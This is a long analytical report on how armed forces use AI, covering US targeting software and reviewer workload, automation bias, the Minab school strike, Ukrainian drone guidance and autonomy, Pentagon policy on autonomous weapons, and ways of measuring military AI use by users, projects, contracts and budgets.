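Usage records confirm that staff used Maven heavily during the war. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that month-to-month use rose by 89% on classified networks and 38% on unclassified ones. At one point users processed about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes) a day. If Maven had 80,000 users, that is 250,000 tokens each a day, about as many as a heavy user of a coding assistant. But summarising a long report uses many tokens whether or not anyone reads the summary, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use had produced.

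### Minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters has 20 people who review proposed targets, each working a 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day if they take no time for meals or meetings.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 144 |
| 342 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 |

A careful check might take 24 minutes: three on the latest image, four comparing it with older ones, five searching maps and websites for civilian uses of the building, ten reading the reports behind the database entry and two recording a decision. At 342 targets a day, the reviewer can finish with 18 minutes to spare on each target. At 1,000, she has to skip the reports. At 5,000, she runs out of time before she finishes examining the latest image. The headquarters would need 167 reviewers to give every target the full check at that rate.

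Reviewers can also start early. If the same 20 people spend 30 days on a list of 1,000 targets, each target gets more than seven hours, so 1,000 strikes on the first day are not proof of hasty review. But buildings change hands, so someone has to look again shortly before the attack. Albergotti reports that human reviewers normally do this in the last 24 to 48 hours. Over two days, the 20 reviewers would have almost 29 minutes per target. That is enough for the full check if nobody adds targets at the last moment, but planners added hundreds in the final weeks before the war with Iran.

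More targets also mean more mistakes, even if reviewers stay just as careful. Suppose 5% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those. At 1,000 targets a day, 10 wrong ones get through, and at 5,000 a day, 50 do. If reviewers facing 5,000 a day are so rushed that they catch only 40% of the wrong ones, 150 get through.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. People may follow a bad recommendation despite evidence against it, or fail to look for a problem because the computer has not raised an alarm. A reviewer with three minutes per target is at particular risk because she has little time to find independent evidence.

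Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to such recommendations in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as highly competent in some cases and less competent in others.

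People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Answers also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

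The participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, not officers with their careers and consciences at stake. Trained staff might be more careful, or they might defer more readily to a system their commander has told them to use. Still, the result suggests that a short course is a poor safeguard if it makes staff comfortable with the software without showing them how it fails.

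Defenders of targeting software reply that it can give people more time to think. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, because staff no longer have to collect information from separate systems. Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. Software can leave reviewers more time for some targets if most of the others are quick to check. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 targets are isolated radar stations and missile sites, and software gathers the evidence so well that a reviewer can check each one in five minutes. The 20 reviewers then have 99 minutes for each of the other 100.

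For this to work, the software has to put the right 100 targets in the difficult group, and the commander has to let the reviewers use the extra time. If he asks for more targets instead, they lose that time. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* similarly warns that armed forces may trade human consideration for speed as AI tools become routine.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegation of rushed review concerns Israel's campaign in Gaza. Israel's Gospel system reportedly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while its Lavender system reportedly marks individual people as suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Some said they spent about 20 seconds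 on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that error rate applied to everyone marked, as many as 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers and the army disagree about what the software did and how carefully people checked its output. The army has not released records that would settle either question.

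### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths.

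The building had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and the US military still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the compound by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Three sources told CNN that the military had disregarded repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

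The database already described the Minab school as a barracks because people had entered it that way, and there is no public evidence that computer vision made the mistake. This kind of mistake is older than AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed outdated maps.

Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they showed the second kind of automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected such warnings.

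Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources blamed people. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have shown that the site was a school. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an early internal finding was also that the technology had not caused the misidentification.

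These accounts and Bloomberg's mostly cover different questions. Albergotti and the early finding trace the misidentification of the building to people and outdated data. Bloomberg's officials describe why nobody caught the error before the attack, and they name reliance on AI as one cause among several. The most plausible reading of the evidence so far is that the software worked as designed but made its users less careful, though this reading rests largely on the accounts of anonymous officials.

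The other causes they name are at least as serious. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. Maven had also shortened much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

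The sorting problem also arises here. A program that set aside difficult targets for longer review might well have classed the school as easy, because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon's report was nearly complete months ago, but officials plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until the Pentagon releases its report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to AI or whether Claude handled any material about the school.

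A check on the age of the data might have prevented the strike. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that planners can set platforms like Maven to flag old information and prompt further verification, so the use of outdated data would be a preventable failure of configuration. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had no equivalent check earlier. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. To catch the error in Minab, the function would have needed either a recent image of the site or access to the separate system where the analyst had recorded the changes in 2019.

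## AI inside weapons: guidance, target recognition and autonomy

Most public evidence on AI inside weapons comes from Ukraine, where the most common weapon of this kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone. This small aircraft, usually with four rotors, carries explosives and a camera, and a pilot steers it into the target by watching the video. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Most of them depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequency. A jammed drone usually crashes or drifts off course.

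AI can take over parts of the pilot's work, so the drone depends less on its link to the pilot. Ukrainian companies tend to develop one ability at a time, often as a module smaller than a bar of soap. A drone with one of the abilities below may therefore lack the others.

| Ability | Use in Ukraine by late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without GPS | In use on long-range drones, limited on small ones | Plan the route and choose the destination |
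| Automatic target recognition | In use to find and label objects | Decide which object to attack |
| Terminal guidance | In use by dozens of units and spreading | Choose the target and start the attack |
| Coordination of several drones | Small trials | Fly or supervise the drones |

### Navigation without GPS

A drone without satellite signals can estimate its position from its own movement. Motion sensors record each acceleration and turn, and a camera measures how far the ground shifts from one frame to the next. The errors add up, so a drone that misjudges distance by 1% will be a kilometre out after 100 km. The software can correct this by searching stored satellite images for the place that matches the view below.

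CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes how Ukraine's long-range drones use this method to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the Russian border. People plan the routes in advance, and a route may have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, received a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission and flew the final approach mostly by hand.

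Small drones have more trouble navigating through jamming. Matching satellite images works best from high up, and Steckler notes that low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent reference pictures. Following the ground from frame to frame works less well from high up because it needs visible detail. The American manufacturer Skydio could at first use this method only below 30 metres and later raised the limit to 300 metres. Some Ukrainian drones use a much cruder "cruise control" that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming.

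### Automatic target recognition

Like the detectors that intelligence analysts use, recognition software on a drone finds an object, classifies it and then tracks it, but it runs on a cheap chip in flight. CSIS reported in 2025 that such software could recognise a target at an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks and civilian cars, among other classes.

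Kyiv Independent's *Up to 12 UK companies to gain access to Ukraine's battlefield data* reports a ministry claim that a detection system trained on footage from Ukrainian drones can find 70% of targets in real time. The claim does not include a false-alarm rate, which matters more for a weapon. For example, if a road carried 100 military trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, software that flagged 70 of the trucks and 5% of the civilian vehicles would produce 170 alerts, 100 of them false. A pilot checking the alerts could reject the false ones, but a drone that attacked everything it flagged would hit more civilian vehicles than military trucks.

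Software that correctly recognises a tank may be unable to tell whether another drone has already destroyed it. Steckler lists this, along with telling combatants from non-combatants, among the contextual decisions that still need more sophisticated models.

### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance has changed the fighting most. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in a field outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot steered an unarmed drone towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car on his screen, saw a red flash that confirmed the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car.

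The TFL-1 module for Ukrainian FPV drones takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres and keeps working if jamming or terrain breaks the link, Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing an article in Le Monde. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network continually updates the target's outline.

That distance lets the drone lock on before it enters the jammed zone, since the portable jammers Russian forces use to protect valuable equipment work within about 200 to 300 metres. The module also removes the delay in the video and control link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A truck driving at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 metres in that time, enough for a pilot to miss it completely.

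The person still chooses the target, which makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon. But if the link fails after the lock, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, and in that time a soldier could surrender or a bus could pull up beside the truck.

Russia has similar weapons. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets its operators have picked, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

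### Seven drones per hit, or one

CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. If each attempt is independent, the average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate. At the midpoints of those ranges, that is about 6.7 drones without autonomous navigation and 1.3 with it.

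Kirichenko (2025) gives a much smaller improvement, from 30–50% to around 80%. The two estimates differ mainly in their starting point. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that very skilled pilots manage 30–50%. Kirichenko's range therefore seems to describe skilled pilots, whom the software helps less.

The result also depends on the module's price. CSIS put it at $50 to $100, and Steckler put it at $300 in August 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* reports $448 for a complete drone with the module, only slightly more than an ordinary one. The table assumes a $400 drone and a $300 module, the highest module price cited here.

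| Pilot | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, without guidance | 15% | 6.7 | $2,670 |
| Typical, with guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $930 |
| Skilled, without guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 |
| Skilled, with guidance | 80% | 1.25 | $875 |

At $300, an autonomy module barely pays for itself when an expert uses it, but it makes an ordinary soldier about as economical as an expert. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which may be worth more to Ukraine than the money saved, since it is short of people.

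A hit doesn't necessarily destroy the target, however. CSIS cautions that the software gets a drone within a "reasonable radius" but cannot reliably strike the weakest part of a tank. Suppose a skilled pilot, who aims for that part, destroys the tank with 60% of his hits, and the software does so with only 30%. With hit rates of 40% for the pilot and 80% for the software, each would destroy a tank with 24% of drones, so the expert would gain nothing from the software. A typical pilot would still do better with the software, even if every one of his own hits destroyed the tank, because it would destroy a tank with 22.5% of drones (75% × 30%), compared with his 15%.

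These hit rates come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in September 2026, describes a more controlled trial of seven companies' systems. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in three attempts.

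A system that hits 75% of the time would pass such a test 84% of the time, so six passes out of seven is about what the CSIS estimate predicts. But three attempts per company are too few to measure a hit rate, and the ministry did not mention jamming or decoys.

### How many drones carry AI guidance

No published figure seems to exist for the share of Ukrainian drones with AI guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range "middle-strike" drones. By September 2026 Ukrainian units were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, according to the ministry.

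The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it didn't say how many there were in January. The increase therefore doesn't show whether AI guidance is still rare or now common. Kyiv Independent gives the ministry's totals for all successful drone strikes as 105,800 in January and 200,218 in June. If 1% of the January strikes used AI guidance, a tenfold rise would bring them to about 5% of the June total. If 10% did, the June share would be 53%.

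Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions over three months in the summer of 2026, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defence source cited by Rozouvan in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. The Hornet can fly more than 200 km. Even if every Hornet had hit, they would have made up less than 2% of Ukraine's successful drone strikes in those months, assuming successful strikes continued at their June pace.

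Fibre-optic cable is a cheap alternative to AI. A drone that unrolls a cable behind it has no radio link to jam, and the pilot keeps control all the way. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, so in that force at least, cable is the main answer to jamming. Axe's "everywhere" is probably too strong. The available numbers better fit Steckler's judgement that most FPV drones are only as effective as their pilots.

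### Coordinating several drones

In a true swarm, drones share what they see and divide up the work themselves. If one finds two trucks, for example, a second drone takes the other truck without waiting for an order. In March 2025 CSIS described swarming in Ukraine as limited to small-scale experiments. Steckler reports that in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which would have reason to promote swarming, called the state of it "overstated".

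The British Army was still testing drone swarms in September 2026. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, reported eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. Reconnaissance is among the first intended tasks.

Drones in a swarm coordinate with each other, whereas most large drone attacks still rely on human operators. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines remotely. An FPV strike still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander to make decisions. Swarming would save a great deal of labour if it worked, so armies keep paying for trials.

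### Weapons that choose their own targets

Armed forces have had weapons that fire automatically for decades. Warships carry guns such as the Phalanx that can track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves, and the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have automatic modes. The crew sets the conditions in advance, and the system attacks whatever meets them. This counts as selecting targets, so these are operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

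Recognizing an incoming missile is much simpler than finding a truck in a wood. Radar measures an object's speed and direction, and few harmless things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Even so, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. It would be new for a weapon to search for people and vehicles on the ground, where civilians resemble the targets.

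Evidence that fully autonomous weapons are in use is weak. CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later, the same paper says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine" and calls the V2U fully autonomous. The first statement is safer because the paper describes no individual attack in which the V2U picked its own target.

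Ukrainian announcements need similar care. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* reports that a system tested in combat near Kharkiv automates 95% of the work of shooting down Shahed-type attack drones. An operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage, which are the steps that matter for the definition of an autonomous weapon. UNN's *The effectiveness of strikes is increasing* reports an official claim about a carrier drone that releases FPV drones up to 300 km away, "capable of autonomously hitting targets", but that description would also fit terminal guidance.

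The Hornet is the most important uncertain case because Ukraine has used so many. Its specification includes autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, but Rozouvan's source did not say whether a person confirms each target. A Hornet strike is a long-range version of the Kyiv test if someone picks out the truck on a video feed, but the Hornet is an autonomous weapon if it flies to a stretch of road and attacks the first truck it recognises. The Ukrainian ministry says a human still decides on every strike.

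An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a partly autonomous drone. The operator guides it to the target area, and if contact fails, the drone finds and identifies the target by itself. The operator therefore chooses the target in general terms, and the drone selects the specific object that matches. The expert warned that an error during a long unsupervised flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, and he expects operators to remain necessary for years.

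Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, compares his drones to calculators and told NPR they were no more likely to rebel than a warehouse of artillery shells. That's true, but few serious critics fear a rebellion. His much better argument for autonomy is that machines decide in microseconds and people need minutes or longer, so Ukraine would lose if it refused to use AI for defensive decisions while its enemy used AI for offensive ones. This applies best to intercepting drones, where seconds count and the target has no crew.

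### Why full autonomy is hard

A small drone can carry only a small computer and battery. According to Steckler, the best object detectors that run on such hardware perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about a scene, and might recognize that a tank has already burned out, are far too slow for use in battle. A larger drone could carry a better computer, but an army would be less willing to sacrifice it to destroy a truck.

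Terminal guidance protects a drone from jamming only at the end of its flight. The pilot still needs a working link to reach the area and choose a target, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones as well. A drone with no pilot would not need the link, but the choice of target would then depend on the recognition software.

Decoys then become a bigger problem. CSIS claims that AI can see through disguises that fool the human eye, but the same study lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing challenges for target recognition. Both can be true, because a model retrained on last month's decoys may tell them from real targets better than a tired pilot can, but only until the enemy builds a different kind.

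Retraining requires footage, and Ukraine has more of it than anyone else willing to share. Its database contains over six million detections of tanks, infantry, drones and other objects, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on it, though these models may perform worse outside Ukrainian terrain, as Maven's did outside the desert. For comparison, Steckler cites a data set of more than 500,000 hours of driving that the robotaxi company Waymo collected where its cars operate. Those cars still need advice from remote staff in difficult situations, even though nobody on their routes is trying to deceive them.

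### The American record

The United States built weapons with target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation decades before Ukraine did. Ukraine's innovation, as Steckler points out, is to build them cheaply and in large numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years under a programme called Replicator, but had delivered only hundreds by August 2025.

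The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025, and a separate initiative, Drone Dominance, is buying small drones for all the services. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a new command for autonomous warfare. CSIS considers buying drones easier than making them work together. The services and manufacturers each have their own control software, so an Army drone that spots a target may be unable to pass it to a Navy munition that is closer.

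The US Air Force is developing much larger uncrewed combat aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. Two prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025 and are in the trial stage.

American companies have gone further in Ukraine than the American armed forces have at home. Perennial Autonomy, the American maker of the Hornet, showed it at a military exercise in California in July 2026. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets that summer. Skydio's first drones in Ukraine did badly because they used fixed radio frequencies, following US Army requirements from the early 2010s that assumed little jamming. The company visited Ukraine over 30 times while developing a better model and has since shipped about 1,000 drones there.

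### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), revised in January 2023, applies to both crewed and remotely operated platforms. Breaking Defense reported that the revision bans no particular weapon and sets no major new limits. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, mostly by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process.

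The main requirement is that senior officials review and approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, in addition to the testing and legal checks that all weapons go through, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems directive*. Exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

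The 90-day deadline that President Trump's June memorandum set for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear from public sources whether the department met it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues for tighter definitions because officials and commentators routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

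Cheap modules make the definitions harder to apply. Under the 2023 text, an American version of the drone in the Kyiv test would be exempt from senior review because a pilot picks the target. The Fourth Law is also testing software that identifies and tracks targets automatically. If an update let the drone attack whatever it recognised, the same hardware would become an autonomous weapon and lose the exemption.

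## Which functions lead when counted by users, projects, contracts, money and strikes

The claim that armed forces use AI mainly for back-office work can be tested by counting users, projects, contracts, money or strikes, and the evidence supports it on only some of these measures. Most of the available figures are American.

| Measure | What it counts | Best current figure | Function that leads | Main bias |
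|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People who open a program | About 500,000 almost daily on GenAI.mil, against 20,000 to 80,000 in total for Maven | Office work | Misses AI that needs no log-in, such as drone guidance |
| Projects | Budget accounts or projects that involve AI | 685 accounts in 2021, more than 300 projects in 2026 | Unknown | The 2021 list omits secret work and running costs |
| Contracts | Maximum value of announced deals | Up to $800 million for LLMs, $450 million for PANDA | No clear leader | Ceilings are not payments, and secret deals are missing |
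| Money | Budget requests | $54.6 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2027 | Weapons | Includes airframes, training and repairs |
| Strikes | Attacks in which AI helped | About 13,000 US targets in Iran in 38 days, and an unknown share of Ukraine's drone strikes | Targeting support or terminal guidance | Gives support functions no credit |

### Users

Office work has by far the most users. Some of GenAI.mil's 500,000 regular users use it for intelligence work. But even with the highest estimate of Maven Smart System users, office work would keep its lead unless 210,000 of GenAI.mil's regular users (42%) were doing intelligence or targeting work.

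The lead is less secure if use is measured by time. If 500,000 people each used a chatbot for ten minutes a day, they would spend about 83,000 hours on it, while 20,000 analysts and planners each working a full eight-hour shift in Maven would spend 160,000. These durations are guesses, but they show that a program with fewer users could take up more working time.

Maintenance and weapons barely appear in user counts. A mechanic can replace a pump because an AI program predicted it would fail, without opening the program. A drone pilot uses AI whenever he lets terminal guidance take over, but he doesn't log in to a portal that would count him as a user.

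Back-office work leads when AI use is counted by users, at least in the United States, where most military personnel who knowingly use AI probably use it for office work.

### The 685 projects of 2021

In December 2020 Congress told the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, to list all of the department's AI activities. The center's April 2021 inventory contained 685 entries, which it found mainly by analysing budget documents for research and procurement. It left out classified programmes and work funded from operations and maintenance accounts, because computers could not yet read those documents. Officials told GAO they could not estimate how many activities were missing.

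The 685 entries are what GAO calls "project and line item accounts" that include AI-related activities, not separate AI systems. An account may fund several systems or only part of one. For example, the Army's Scarlet Dragon target-recognition software got about 70% of its funding from Project Maven and the rest from the Tactical Radio Application Extension programme. A budget search could therefore count Scarlet Dragon twice, with one of the two entries under a name that suggests radios.

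| Part of the department | Research accounts | Procurement accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| All | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The Army has almost three times as many entries as the Air Force and Space Force together, but it may not use more AI. The Air Force may pay for AI through fewer, larger accounts or through classified ones.

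Research accounts make up 88% of the list. GAO says this is consistent with officials' statements that most of the department's AI was still in development, especially AI for warfighting. But the center left out operations accounts, where systems in regular use would tend to appear, and this made a high research share likely. If those accounts contained another 500 AI activities, the research share would fall to 51%.

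A system funded from a research account may already be finished. An official explaining the 2027 drone request said the department can buy items with research and development money, though it typically doesn't buy large quantities of a single item with it, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The inventory doesn't record each project's function, which is its biggest weakness for comparing functions. The budget documents contained too little detail for the department to tell whether a project was for warfighting, logistics or something else. GAO compared project titles with the department's 88 major weapon systems and found clearly identified AI projects for 17 of them. Most of the 685 entries had no link to a specific system.

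Some projects would have been hard to classify even with better descriptions. The center's Smart Sensor, for example, was a prototype that flew on a drone, recognised threats and sent video of them to analysts. It could count as intelligence analysis because analysts use the video, or as part of a weapon if the drone is armed.

Intelligence analysis may well have been ahead of support work in using AI in 2022. Project Maven was one of the few warfighting projects already in operation. GAO found that year that predictive maintenance had made limited progress, and GenAI.mil did not yet exist. GAO's finding about warfighting therefore doesn't show that the AI already in use was in support work.

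Officials did not agree on what was in use. Staff in the Pentagon's research and engineering office told GAO that the department was just starting to explore deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and had none in use. Yet Maven's computer vision almost certainly relied on deep learning. The staff may have had a narrower definition in mind or known little about Maven. GAO surveyed 39 organisations across the department and found no consistent definition of AI or way of tracking it.

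The inventory therefore supports a claim only about the stages of development of unclassified work in 2021. It neither supports nor refutes the claim that most military AI projects are for the back office.

### Later inventories

The Joint AI Center planned a second version that would add operations funding, classified work and the amounts spent. It hoped to meet Congress's remaining requirements, including better figures for individual contracts, by August 2022. The official in charge warned that the information might still be incomplete.

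GAO recommended a full plan for the inventory and has since closed that recommendation as implemented because the Pentagon sent the White House budget office a roadmap for collecting the data, though not a finished inventory. The Pentagon also issued a common AI vocabulary in September 2023, which should make a future count easier to interpret.

The Pentagon is building more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story about a GAO review published in October. This is less than half the earlier count of 685, but it does not show a decline, because the earlier list counted budget accounts and the newer figure counts projects under development.

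For that review, GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the projects. KJZZ mentions identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, which are all intelligence or combat tasks. Ten projects are too few to show how the others divide between support work, intelligence and combat. Military Times describes the respondents as ten components of the department, so each component may have supplied one project. If so, a small agency would count as much in the sample as the Army.

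### The civilian list of 3,611 uses

The US government also publishes a much larger inventory of AI use cases, but it has no entries from the armed forces. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out their national security uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The health department reported the most (447), followed by NASA (425) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (367).

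The list still shows what a similar Pentagon inventory could reveal. It includes planned uses, pilot projects, active systems and retired ones, according to FedScoop, so the total overstates how much AI is in use. About 9% of the entries, or 325, were retired.

The growth rate is also uncertain because sources start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% in a year, measured from the original total of 1,757 uses. An update later added about 370 uses to that total, according to FedScoop's *Generative AI use is ‘escalating rapidly’ in federal agencies, GAO finds*, which reports growth of nearly 70% from the higher figure.

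Earlier civilian inventories contained many errors. GAO reviewed only civilian agencies and found that just five of the 20 that submitted lists gave comprehensive information about every use. FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports* adds that several lists contained duplicates and two included technology that was not AI. GAO counted 375 public uses at NASA, but the government's combined list showed only 33.

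Chatbots also make up a small share of these inventories. Microsoft's Copilot assistant appears in 102 of the 3,611 entries, or about 3%, although a single entry can cover software on thousands of computers. In the earlier review, about half of all civilian uses were scientific. A later GAO study of 11 agencies found that generative AI grew from 32 uses to 282 in a year, while all AI uses grew from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI accounted for nearly half of that growth and a quarter of the later total. The agencies used it mainly for internal operations.

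Office work could make up almost any share of a Pentagon list of AI uses, depending on what counts as one entry. If GenAI.mil were a single entry, it would count for less than the six or seven maintenance models that one service might list separately. If each of the more than 100,000 agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil were an entry, office work would make up over 99% of a list that also included the 685 accounts from 2021.

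### Contracts

Support functions rank fairly high by the value of announced contracts. The Air Force can spend up to $450 million on PANDA, its maintenance software. The Pentagon's contracts with four LLM suppliers are worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. In intelligence analysis, NGA has planned a data-labelling effort worth more than $700 million.

These are well-publicised examples, not a complete record. Their values are upper limits that cover different periods, and the Pentagon may spend much less.

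The ranking could also easily change, because one LLM contract can cover several functions. Staff use the suppliers' models to draft memos, but the Pentagon is also bringing such models onto classified networks where staff analyse intelligence and plan operations. If just over $50 million of the $800 million went to intelligence analysis, that function would overtake office work. Project Maven's budget is classified, so announced contracts probably understate spending on both intelligence and targeting.

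It is also hard to decide which contracts to include. For example, most awards under NGA's Luno programme involve some AI. Counting their full value as AI spending would make intelligence analysis's share look larger, even if people did most of the work. The same rule would count the full price of a missile as AI spending because it contains a small AI chip.

Some of the larger AI deals the Pentagon has made public are for maintenance and office work, but that isn't enough evidence to conclude that support functions receive most of the contract money.

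### Money

Budgets give the opposite impression from user counts. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the successor to the Replicator drone programme. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), so the request is about 240 times as large.

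Much of the increase probably comes from moving money between headings. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, which puts the request at $53.6 billion, that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts". It covers procurement, operations and maintenance, training and sustainment. A heading that sounds like AI could therefore include new propellers, pilot training and motor repairs. It may also include reconnaissance drones, which are not weapons.

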